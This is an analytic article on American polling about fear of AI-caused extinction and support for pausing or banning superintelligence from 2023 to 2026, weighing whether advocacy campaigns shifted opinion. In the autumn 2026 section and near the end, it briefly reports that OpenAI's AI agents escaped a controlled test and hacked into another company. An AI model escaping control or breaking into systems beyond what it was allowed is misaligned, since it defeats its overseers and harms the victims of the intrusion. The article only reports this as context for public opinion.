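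The question has faults that affect every survey in the series. In the second poll of April 2023, 43% were concerned about the human race ending for any reason, but 46% were concerned about AI ending it and 66% about nuclear weapons doing so. YouGov attributes this to the conjunction fallacy, people's tendency to find a specific story more convincing than the general statement that includes it. A commenter on the forum post *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it* argues that "how concerned" is ambiguous, because some people may answer according to how likely they think extinction is and others according to how bad it would be.

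These faults make 46% or 43% a poor estimate of how many people seriously fear extinction. They affect comparisons over time less, because if the wording adds five points to every survey, the difference between any two surveys stays the same.

### Testing the rise from March to June

YouGov reported the 43% in June 2025 as an increase from 37% in March. These two surveys are the easiest in the series to compare because they came less than four months apart, covered the same population and used the same targets for weighting by party and past vote. Each has a margin of error of about 4 points.

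1. A margin of error at 95% confidence is 1.96 standard errors, where a standard error is the typical distance by which chance moves a figure. Each survey's standard error is therefore 4 ÷ 1.96, or about 2 points.
2. Because chance affects the two surveys independently, the standard error of the difference is √(2.04² + 2.04²), or about 2.9 points.
3. The margin of error of the difference is 1.96 × 2.9, or about 5.7 points.
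4. The rise was 6 points, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.3 to 11.7 points.

The interval excludes zero, so the rise is statistically significant, but only just. If opinion hadn't changed, two surveys of this size would still differ by 6 points or more about 4% of the time. The true rise could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 11 points.

Rounding alone could affect whether the difference is significant. The published 37% could be anything from 36.5% to 37.5%, and the 43% anything from 42.5% to 43.5%, so the gap between the two samples was between 5 and 7 points. With a gap of 5 points, the interval would run from −0.7 to 10.7, which includes zero, so the difference would not be significant.

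YouGov also had many results to choose from, because its March survey measured more than 20 attitudes to AI. If YouGov repeated them all in June and none had really changed, about one would still have passed this test by luck, and pollsters naturally lead their articles with results that moved. The extinction question wasn't an arbitrary pick, since YouGov had followed it for two years, but this possibility is still a reason to treat a borderline result cautiously.

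The December 2024 survey, which YouGov drew from the same panel and population, found 36%, and YouGov described the March figure as little changed from it. Combining the two surveys, each with a margin of about 4 points, gives a firmer starting point of 36.5%, with a standard error of 1.4 points. Concern in June was 6.5 points higher, and the interval for that rise is 1.6 to 11.4 points. A low March result due to chance is therefore unlikely to explain the whole rise, although an unusually worried sample in June still could.

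The share who were "very concerned" rose only from 14% to 16%, which could easily be due to chance. Two-thirds of the overall increase in concern was in the "somewhat concerned" group. The evidence from the first half of 2025 therefore suggests that more people reported some concern, but there is no good evidence that more people were frightened.

### A return to the level of 2023

Whether the June 2025 figure of 43% counts as a rise depends on the starting point. It was 6 points higher than in March 2025 and 7 points higher than in December 2024, but the same as in November 2023 and 3 points lower than in April 2023.

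Concern fell by 10 points between April 2023 and December 2024, which is more than it later rose. The fall was far larger than chance or the switch to citizens could explain. The series has no reading between November 2023 and the end of November 2024, so it doesn't show when in that year most of the fall took place.

YouGov's other question about extinction also showed little change over the longer period, with about as many people choosing AI as a likely cause in August 2025 as in 2023. YouGov did not repeat that question in spring 2025, so the results can't confirm the rise between March and June.

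YouGov also apparently published no result for its question about concern between the end of June 2025 and the end of March 2026. Yudkowsky and Soares's book and the Future of Life Institute's Statement both came out in that period, when a reading would have been most useful. The Yahoo/YouGov poll of October 2025 can't substitute for one, because its 53% comes from a question about how likely AI was to destroy humanity rather than how concerned people were.

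The spring 2026 survey found 45%. That is only 2 points above June, a difference that could easily be chance or an effect of the longer questionnaire. But it makes it much less likely that the June sample was a fluke. The June and spring 2026 surveys average 44%, compared with 36.5% for the two winter surveys before them. The interval for this 7.5-point difference is about 3.5 to 11.5. (Grouping the surveys after seeing the results flatters the comparison a little.)

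The share of people who were not very or not at all concerned about the danger also fell, from 49% in March 2025 to 38% in spring 2026. Among those who gave an opinion, the share who were concerned rose from 43% to 54% over the same period, close to the 53% recorded in April 2023.

If the 2026 sample had simply contained more pessimists, other measures of mood in the same survey should have changed too. The share expecting AI to have negative effects on society did rise, from 40% to 46%. But when people picked words for their feelings about advances in AI, 54% chose "cautious" and 47% chose "concerned" in both years, and "scared" went from 22% to 23%. It is odd that fear of extinction grew by 8 points while the share who called themselves scared barely changed. Perhaps those who joined the "somewhat concerned" had a mild worry that they wouldn't describe as fear.

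The series also gives no sign that belief in smarter-than-human AI rose with concern about extinction. In March 2025, 60% of Americans thought that AI already was more intelligent than people or was likely to become so, and in spring 2026, 54% did. That 6-point fall is as large as the rise in extinction concern between March and June 2025, and just as close to the limit of what chance could produce.

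Other YouGov results are easy to mistake for part of this series. In February and March 2026, YouGov found 41% concerned that "a technology" would cause the end of the human race. Charting that result between the 43% from June 2025 and the 45% found a few weeks after it would show a dip and recovery caused by the change in wording.

YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, published in September 2026, reports that concern rose 19 points among liberals, from 42% in 2023 to 61%, but barely changed among conservatives, from 45% to 44%. If a quarter of adults are liberals and nobody else changed their views, the national figure would be about 5 points higher than in 2023.

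Liberals may not have moved in 2025. In the Yahoo/YouGov poll that October, Republicans were still more likely than Democrats to expect AI to destroy humanity. The two polls differ in their questions and in how they group people, but the comparison makes it plausible that much of the divide opened in 2026.

### No repeated question about a ban

There is no similar series for support for a ban. The three main 2025 polls on stopping superintelligence each used a different question, asked only once. Support was 60% in ControlAI's poll in January, 67% in Verasight's around the beginning of August, and 64% in Bryson Gillette's around the beginning of October. On a chart, these results would look like a rise followed by a slight fall.

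That chart would not show whether opinion changed, because the first poll was British and the others American, and each asked about a different proposal. These differences could easily move the result by more than 7 points, and they could mask a real change in opinion in either direction.

Repeating one of these questions would have detected only a fairly large change in opinion. If Bryson Gillette had put its question to another 2,000 people, with a realistic margin of error of about 2.7 points in each poll, support would have had to change by nearly 4 points to stand out from chance. Even identical wording doesn't guarantee comparable results, as the 8-point drop between YouGov's two polls on a six-month pause showed.

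The closest thing to a repeated question is about regulation. In YouGov's March 2025 survey, 41% wanted AI to be "much more regulated" and another 30% "somewhat more". In its spring 2026 survey, 48% wanted much more regulation and 27% somewhat more. The total rose from 71% to 75%, which could be due to chance, but the 7-point rise in "much more" is a little too large for that. Some people who had wanted somewhat more regulation seem to have come to want much more.

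That is a modest shift toward stricter rules over a year, and some or all of it may have happened after 2025 ended. The result also concerns rules for AI as a whole, and people can want stricter rules without wanting a ban. It therefore doesn't show whether support for a ban rose, fell or stayed the same.

### The polls of autumn 2026

By September 2026 the subject was in the news every day. Over the summer OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company. A researcher at Anthropic then resigned publicly over the danger AI posed to humanity, and the heads of several AI companies said that development should slow down. Pollsters responded by asking many new questions. The last column of the table gives the 2025 result for the same question, where one exists.

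| Pollster, 2026 | Subject of the question | Result | Same question in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University, released 30 September | Future AI threatening human survival | 73% concerned | None reported |
| The same | Harm or good in daily life | 53% more harm, 34% more good | 44% more harm in April |
| Politico, 13–15 September | Risk of AI destroying humanity | 63% at least moderate | None reported |
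| The same | Pausing AI development | 48% for, 31% against | None reported |
| Reuters/Ipsos, to 20 September | Slowing AI development | 55% good, 13% bad | None reported |
| The same | AI's impact on society | 39% negative, 11% positive | None, first asked in March 2026 |
| AP-NORC, published 8 October | Speed of AI development | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow | None reported |
| Associated Press, published 16 September | AI's effect on the environment, Democrats only | About two-thirds highly concerned | About half |

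The 73% from Quinnipiac University is hard to compare with YouGov's 45% from the spring because the questions differed. Quinnipiac asked whether future AI systems "could potentially threaten" human survival, whereas YouGov asks about AI causing the end of the human race. A person can be concerned about a potential threat and still expect humanity to deal with it. The same caution applies to the 38% in Quinnipiac's poll who were very concerned, about twice YouGov's share.

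About 2% of Quinnipiac's respondents gave no answer, while 18% of YouGov's said they weren't sure. Excluding these people, the figures are 74% and 54%, which narrows the gap between the polls from 28 points to about 20. The remaining gap could come from the softer wording, a change in opinion over six months, or both, and the published results don't show which.

Quinnipiac had no earlier figure of its own for comparison. Its first poll on AI, in April 2025, focused on daily life, education, medicine and jobs, and its published findings don't seem to include any on human survival.

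Politico's survey is harder to interpret because accounts of it differ. Public First, a London research firm, questioned 2,064 adults online. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 17% believed that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, which add up to the 63% in the headlines. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* quotes Politico as saying that those people think AI "could destroy humanity one day". The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) says that about two-thirds warned of "moderate risk", but only 26% chose that answer and the other 37% chose a stronger one.

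Someone who puts the chance of disaster at only 5% could reasonably call the risk moderate, since few people would board a plane with those odds. Only 37% thought the risk was significant or worse. Figures in The Blaze, a conservative outlet, add up to 72% of people on the left and 61% on the right seeing at least a moderate risk. The left was also keener on a pause, by 58% to 44%. The Blaze nevertheless stresses how closely the two sides agreed, and 17% of each did choose the most extreme answer.

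Support for a pause is very unlikely to have collapsed during a year of alarming news, although Politico's 48% is lower than the 64% and 67% found in 2025. Politico apparently asked people to choose between a pause and continued development, and 22% didn't know which they preferred. Verasight and Bryson Gillette had asked about pauses that would end once there was proof of safety or stronger regulation, and such pauses are easier to accept.

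Reuters and Ipsos asked about an even milder idea, slowing AI development. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 55% of 1,277 adults thought this would be a good thing and 13% a bad thing, while the rest were unsure or didn't answer. The question didn't specify who would slow development or how. By then, 69% had followed the news that AI companies themselves wanted to slow down, so supporting a slowdown no longer meant opposing the industry.

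Quinnipiac's question was more informative because it gave people four options for what American AI companies should do. It found that 47% wanted them to slow down and 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful AI until somebody could evaluate its safety. In the same month, CBS News found very few people who wanted to stop AI completely. Quinnipiac's result shows that a halt can keep the support of a sizeable minority even when "slow down" is an option, provided that it applies only to powerful systems and has a condition for ending. But Quinnipiac asked this after a summer of incidents, and without a 2025 result nobody can tell whether the share had risen from a year earlier.

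Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports on the AP-NORC poll, a joint project of the Associated Press and a research centre at the University of Chicago. About three-quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. About eight in ten adults considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. The 64% happens to match the Future of Life Institute's figure for superhuman AI, but people who think AI is developing too fast may only want it to slow down.

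Some pollsters reported a rise in 2026. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, the share who thought AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August to 39%, although two surveys with margins of 3 points can easily differ by that much by chance. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats considered the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans. This party gap fits the widening gap between liberals and conservatives on extinction, but it is about AI's risks in general.

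Only two questions in the table have a 2025 baseline, and neither is about extinction or a ban. Democrats' concern about AI and the environment rose from about half to about two-thirds. Quinnipiac's figure for harm in daily life was 55% in March and 53% in September. The increase since 2025 on the Quinnipiac question therefore came before the summer's incidents, and the weeks of warnings about human survival didn't add to it.

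## Can any rise be credited to the year's advocacy?

No published poll gives a good reason to credit the 2025 campaigns with making Americans more afraid of AI. Fear of extinction rose between March and June, before Yudkowsky and Soares's book and the Future of Life Institute's Statement came out. Several everyday worries about AI rose over the same period. Experiments suggest that warnings about extinction can influence people who read them, but nobody knows how many people the year's warnings reached, and the polls were too small to detect an effect of one or two percentage points.

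Crediting a campaign with a change in opinion takes four things:

- **A measured change.** Pollsters must have put the same question to similar samples at least twice and got different answers.
- **The right order.** The campaign must have come before the change.
- **Exposure.** Enough people must have come across the message, directly or second-hand, to produce a change of that size.
- **A comparison group.** Some people must have missed the campaign but lived through the same news, so that their answers show what would have happened anyway.

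People often credit a campaign with a rise in concern without checking whether concern also rose among people who didn't see it. Suppose concern about extinction rises from 40% to 50% among people who saw a campaign's videos, and from 38% to 46% among people who didn't. Concern rose by 8 points without the videos, so the best estimate of their effect is 2 points rather than 10.

No pollster appears to have asked the same question about banning superintelligence twice in 2025, so support for a ban fails the first of these tests. The remaining tests can be applied only to fear of extinction from AI.

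### What came before the rise

In YouGov's surveys, the share of Americans concerned about AI ending the human race rose from 37% in early March to 43% in late June. Neither the book nor the Statement can have contributed to this rise, because YouGov finished the June interviews on the 30th, 11 weeks before the book went on sale and 16 weeks before the Statement.

Two of the year's four main efforts began early enough to have contributed to any rise. ControlAI went public in February, but it focused mainly on British politicians, while YouGov's series covers Americans. It also launched before the March survey, so the 37% recorded then would already include any immediate effect. The *AI 2027* scenario is a better candidate because it appeared in the United States on 3 April, between the two surveys.

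YouGov didn't ask about extinction again until June, so its figures can't show whether concern jumped in April. But it asked about AI's effects on society from 23 to 25 April, three weeks after the scenario came out. The share expecting positive effects had risen from 29% in March to 36%, while the negative share had barely moved. The scenario evidently didn't make the public more pessimistic about AI right away, though it could have frightened some people about extinction without changing their view of AI in general, or taken longer to spread.

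Optimism rose and fell for the rest of the year, but the changes didn't match the timing of the campaigns. It was 26% in June, and YouGov measured it at 32% in August and 26% in January 2026. The biggest drop came between April and June, when none of the four efforts was new. The book and the Statement both came out between August and January, but the drop over that period only returned optimism to its June level, and chance alone can produce a difference of nearly 6 points between two surveys of this size.

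To measure whether the book or the Statement changed opinion, a pollster would have needed to poll shortly before it and again shortly after. Bryson Gillette conducted its interviews after the book came out and before the Statement, but the poll had no wave from before the book, and the Future of Life Institute doesn't seem to have repeated it after the Statement.

YouGov's extinction question provides the closest thing to a before-and-after comparison. Concern rose by only 2 points between June 2025 and spring 2026. Given sampling error, the true change could be anywhere from a 4-point fall to an 8-point rise. The book and the Statement may have raised concern a little, but these figures don't show that they did.

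### Did fear of extinction rise more than other worries?

A campaign about extinction should raise fear of extinction more than worry about deepfakes, while general unease should raise both. Other worries can therefore serve as a rough substitute for the missing comparison group. The March figures in the table come from YouGov's full results, and the June figures come from YouGov's article on the later survey.

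| Worry about AI | Answers counted | March 2025 | June 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading deepfakes | Very concerned | 58% | 63% | +5 |
| Dependence on technology | Very concerned | 45% | 50% | +5 |
| Less human creativity and drive | Very concerned | 44% | 49% | +5 |
| Less face-to-face contact | Very concerned | 41% | 46% | +5 |
| End of the human race | Very or somewhat concerned | 37% | 43% | +6 |
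| End of the human race | Very concerned | 14% | 16% | +2 |

The share of people who were very concerned about extinction rose by 2 points, compared with 5 points for each of the other worries. The 6-point rise for extinction is not comparable with those 5-point rises because it also includes people who were only somewhat concerned.

That comparison is a little unfair to the campaigners, because far fewer people are close to being very concerned about extinction. Suppose people's worry about each subject follows a bell curve, and everybody's worry rises by about an eighth of a standard deviation. Where opinion is evenly divided, many people are near the threshold, so the shift raises 45% to 50%. The same shift raises 37% to about 42%, but 14% to only about 17%, because fewer people are near a threshold that far from the middle of the curve.

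YouGov's extinction figures were 16% and 43%, so a general increase in worry, with no additional rise specific to extinction, predicts both to within a point. People without a settled view on extinction may answer from their overall feeling about AI.

This comparison is not strong evidence. Each survey has a margin of error of about 4 points, so the close match is partly luck, and the surveys could have missed an extra effect of a few points on worry about extinction. YouGov's March survey covered 15 worries besides extinction, but its June article reported increases for only four. If the other 11 hardly moved, the typical worry rose by less than 5 points and the rise for extinction stands out more.

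Unease about AI also rose unevenly. The share of people with little or no trust in AI to give accurate information rose by 7 points, but distrust of its ethical decisions rose only from 65% to 67%, and workers' concern about their own jobs didn't rise at all. In the previous three months, the share expecting AI to harm society had risen from 34% to 40%, while concern about extinction had changed by only one point. These two measures don't always rise together, at least in samples of this size.

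The campaigns could also have raised the other worries, since someone who reads that AI may kill everyone might start to distrust it in general. The comparison would then hide part of the campaigns' effect. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, found some evidence of this kind of spillover. In their first experiment, headlines about catastrophe raised belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by 0.28 on a five-point scale, and belief that it could cause more immediate harms by 0.18. In a later experiment the increases were 0.25 and 0.12, and the effect on immediate harms was no longer statistically significant.

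If the campaigns had affected people the way those headlines did, fear of extinction should have risen one and a half to two times as much as the other worries. YouGov's results don't show that pattern, but its samples are too small to rule it out.

### How many people would a campaign have to reach?

A campaign's effect on a national poll is the share of people it reaches multiplied by the share of those people whose answer it changes. Nobody has measured either share for 2025, so the numbers here are assumptions. Suppose a campaign reaches 5% of American adults, about 13 million people, and changes the answers of 10% of them from unconcerned to concerned. National concern then rises by 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, or half a percentage point.

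The number of people a pollster must interview, both before and after, to detect such a change is roughly

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the true shares before and after. The 1.96 sets the usual 95% standard for calling a change significant. The 0.84 gives the pollster an 80% chance of meeting that standard if the change is real, which statisticians call 80% power. If concern goes from 40% to 40.5%, *n* comes to about 150,000 people in each poll. YouGov interviews about 1,100.

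The formula assumes a random sample with equal weights. With weights as uneven as those in YouGov's March survey, the pollster would need about 1.85 times as many people. The table gives both sample sizes for several invented combinations of reach and persuasion, all starting from 40%.

| Share of adults reached | Share of those who change their answer | National change | People per poll, equal weights | People per poll, YouGov's weights |
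|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 0.5 points | 150,000 | 280,000 |
| 20% | 5% | 1 point | 38,000 | 70,000 |
| 20% | 10% | 2 points | 9,500 | 17,500 |
| 60% | 10% | 6 points | 1,100 | 2,000 |

A survey the size of YouGov's has an 80% chance of detecting a change only if the change is about 8 points or more, so a campaign could have persuaded millions of people without producing a detectable change. But for advocacy to explain the whole 6-point rise in spring 2025, it would have had to reach 60% of American adults and change the answers of one in ten of those it reached. Before July, the only new effort aimed at Americans was an online scenario.

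No pollster seems to have published figures on how many Americans had heard of the book or the Statement. Even if all 71,390 people who signed the Statement were American, they would make up about 0.03% of the country's adults, but many more people must have seen the news about it.

Internet searches are another rough guide. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) report in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low despite the pause letter of March 2023 and the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction two months later. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when news spread about a teenager's suicide after conversations with ChatGPT. This measure misses people who saw a headline and didn't look further, and people who searched for the book by its title. Several of the researchers work for campaign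 groups, and they argue that campaigners should talk about jobs and children rather than extinction, so they had some interest in finding that extinction gets little public attention.

The strongest evidence that awareness is growing comes from the Existential Risk Observatory's *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*. The observatory, a nonprofit that tries to raise awareness of the danger, asks Americans to list three events that could cause human extinction within 100 years, without suggesting any. The share listing AI, robots or something similar rose from 7% in December 2022 to 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024 and 24% in the latest survey. Chance would not easily produce the last increase, even with only 300 people in each survey.

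The 2025 campaigns might have helped, but the observatory took no reading between April 2024 and its latest survey, so its data can't show when in that period awareness grew. It recruits through Prolific, an online marketplace for research participants, and admits that the method is rough and that some people don't take the questions seriously. In YouGov's much larger samples, respondents choosing from a list of possible causes of extinction picked AI about as often in August 2025 as in 2023. Neither question shows whether people had heard of any campaign. Someone who knows the argument well but thinks nuclear war, a pandemic and an asteroid are more likely would count as unaware.

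### An evening at Harvard

The most direct evidence that the book's argument changes minds comes from a public event on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, who wrote the book with Yudkowsky, gave a 13-minute talk. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, both drawing out his case and raising counterarguments. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports attendees' answers to an anonymous survey taken before and after the event.

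In the survey, attendees estimated how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, assuming that companies went ahead largely unimpeded. They picked one of seven ranges, such as 40–60%. The average estimate, calculated from the midpoints of the ranges, rose from 50.5% to 56.9% among the 89 people who answered both times. Of these, 29 raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 did not change it.

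People who knew less about the subject beforehand moved further:

| How much they had heard before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

(One more person had heard nothing at all.)

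Most of the public are newcomers too, so if newcomers are the easiest to persuade, a campaign that reached them could have a larger effect than one aimed at people who follow AI closely. But the survey asked about prior knowledge only after the event. Someone who was surprised by the talk might well have concluded that they hadn't known much before it, which would make newcomers look more persuadable than they are.

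These newcomers had also chosen to spend an evening hearing why AI might kill everyone. The audience's average starting estimate of 50.5% was about three times the 16.2% that AI researchers gave in 2023 to a similar question, although the researchers weren't asked to assume unimpeded development. An audience that already finds the idea plausible may be easier to persuade than people who think it absurd.

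The study had no control group, such as people who heard a talk on another subject, so the 6-point rise includes any change that would have happened over the hour anyway, for example because people thought about the question for longer. People who had just heard a speaker argue for a high number might also have felt some pressure to give one, as Kestin and Soares acknowledge. Soares was also studying the effect of his own talk, in support of an argument he has made for years.

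The comparison covers only 89 of the roughly 180 people who attended. Another 40 answered only the first survey, and some of them may have left early because they weren't convinced. If nobody outside the 89 had changed their estimate, the average rise among all attendees would have been about 3 points.

Kestin and Soares conclude that a public event can meaningfully shift how people see the risk. That is probably right in the short term, but they didn't survey anyone again later. The finding does little to explain the 2025 polls, because the event took place after the year had ended. Reaching 5% of American adults would also take about 74,000 events of 180 people each. Books and videos reach far more people, but most viewers of a short video spend much less than an hour on it.

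### Experiments with random groups

Randomised experiments avoid many of these problems, because they supply a true comparison group.

Hoes and Gilardi ran three such experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines, with short opening texts, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about present-day harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten the headlines from real ones in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the tone consistent.

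The catastrophe headlines raised belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, as if one reader in four had moved up a point and the rest had not changed. On a ten-point scale, the rise was 0.31 points, which is smaller relative to the scale, and it was not reliable after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they were testing.

So extinction warnings can work, but the experimental conditions favored them. Participants read five alarming headlines in a row and answered straight away. Outside an experiment, a person might see one such headline among hundreds about other things, and a pollster might not call for months. But a real campaign can repeat its message many times, which the experiments didn't test. Even after reading about catastrophe, participants thought immediate harms from AI were more likely.

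Being more worried doesn't necessarily lead people to want a ban. An older experiment came closer to testing whether it does. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 1,936 adults from a probability-based panel in March 2020. Some read a sentence saying that AI "brings many dangers, will disrupt lives, and could spell the end of humanity". Everyone then answered three questions, on developing AI, funding research with public money, and banning AI altogether. The researchers combined the answers into a score from 0 (hostile to AI) to 4 (supportive).

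The warning lowered the average score from 2.50 to 2.41, a difference that chance could easily explain. Support was significantly higher, at 2.59, among people who had read a sentence about AI's benefits than among those who had read the warning. The lowest score, 2.22, came from people who saw the warning with pictures of murderous film robots. One sentence is a weak treatment, and in 2020 most people had never used a chatbot. The question was also about all AI, and a person can want superintelligence banned and still support the rest. But the result doesn't support the idea that merely mentioning extinction turns people towards a ban.

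Some smaller studies with weaker methods report much larger effects. In a pilot by Wilson, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, people read a three-minute article on superintelligence. Afterward, 52% said they had become moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks, and 56% said they had become more supportive of federal regulation. Asking people whether an article changed their minds encourages them to say yes, and few can accurately judge whether it did.

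The before-and-after study of Americans and Dutch people described in *Paper Summary* counted a message as effective for anyone who gave a higher probability of extinction afterwards, and as having no effect on everyone else, including people whose estimate fell. Under that rule, a message that does nothing would still seem to work on anyone whose second estimate happened to be higher. Applied to the Harvard audience, the rule would count the 33% who moved up but not the 7% who moved down.

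Campaigners have also tested how extinction compares with other subjects. On 20 and 21 October 2025, just before the Statement's release, Trippenbach and colleagues showed 1,063 Americans 15 sets of four messages and asked them to pick the most and least compelling in each set. The 18 messages covered six themes. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and messages about extinction did worst. The test ranked messages against each other and didn't measure whether opinions changed, so the extinction messages may still have had an effect. But if people find extinction the least compelling reason to act on AI, it is harder to believe that extinction campaigns moved the polls.

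### The best case for the campaigns

Advocacy may have stopped concern from falling. People seem to have become more relaxed about AI in 2023 and 2024, and without the campaigns that trend might have continued. But polls alone can't show whether the campaigns prevented a decline, and the same explanation could be offered for any campaign whose figures failed to rise, so it needs some independent support.

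The history of the extinction question gives little reason to credit a rise to the year's advocacy. Concern fell by 10 points between April 2023, days after the pause letter, and December 2024. If the warnings of 2023 caused that year's high figures, most of their effect had worn off by the end of 2024. If nothing sustains such effects, those of an early campaign like *AI 2027* would have faded too.

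A more promising argument is that advocacy works indirectly. In the Future of Life Institute's poll, people said they got their information about AI mainly from social media, traditional news and science communicators, and university researchers were among the sources they trusted most on AI safety. A petition led by Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio could therefore influence someone who has never heard of it, through a news report that leading scientists fear superintelligence. Despite their doubts about extinction messages, Trippenbach and colleagues cite *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, as a single broadcast that got people thinking about an issue.

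Effects of this kind are very hard to detect in a survey. News coverage reaches both people who have heard of the campaign and people who haven't, so the two groups would change together and comparing them wouldn't reveal the effect. Experiments on individuals also miss these effects. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people come to treat AI systems as human, notes that Hoes and Gilardi's results don't settle how extinction warnings affect institutions, funding and the political agenda.

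ControlAI set out to persuade lawmakers, and more than 100 of them signed its statement during 2025. If the majority it found in January 2025 already existed, the group needed politicians to act on that majority rather than enlarge it, so it could have succeeded completely without any change in the polls.

The campaigners also argue that their work had its effect in 2026, when large majorities told pollsters they were worried about human survival and the heads of AI companies called for a slower pace. The book and the Statement may have prepared people to see OpenAI's runaway agents as a warning about losing control rather than an ordinary hack. But AI agents breaking into another company would have alarmed people even without the book and the Statement. The company heads' warnings also reached far more people than most petitions do.

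The share of Americans expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives had already risen by March 2026, when Quinnipiac University (2026) repeated its question of April 2025. This time the book and the Statement could have contributed, since they came out between the two surveys. So could Amazon's job cuts, the lawsuits over chatbots and the flood of AI-generated video, which all have more to do with daily life. In the March survey, 51% said AI was developing faster than they had expected and only 8% said slower, so many people may simply have been reacting to the technology.

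The Statement doesn't explain the pattern by political outlook particularly well either. The institute recruited Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, apparently to reach the American right, but YouGov found that concern about extinction rose among liberals, not conservatives, between 2023 and September 2026. Famous signatories on the left might have influenced their admirers, but if the Statement's unusual alliance had worked as intended, some of the increase should have been on the right.
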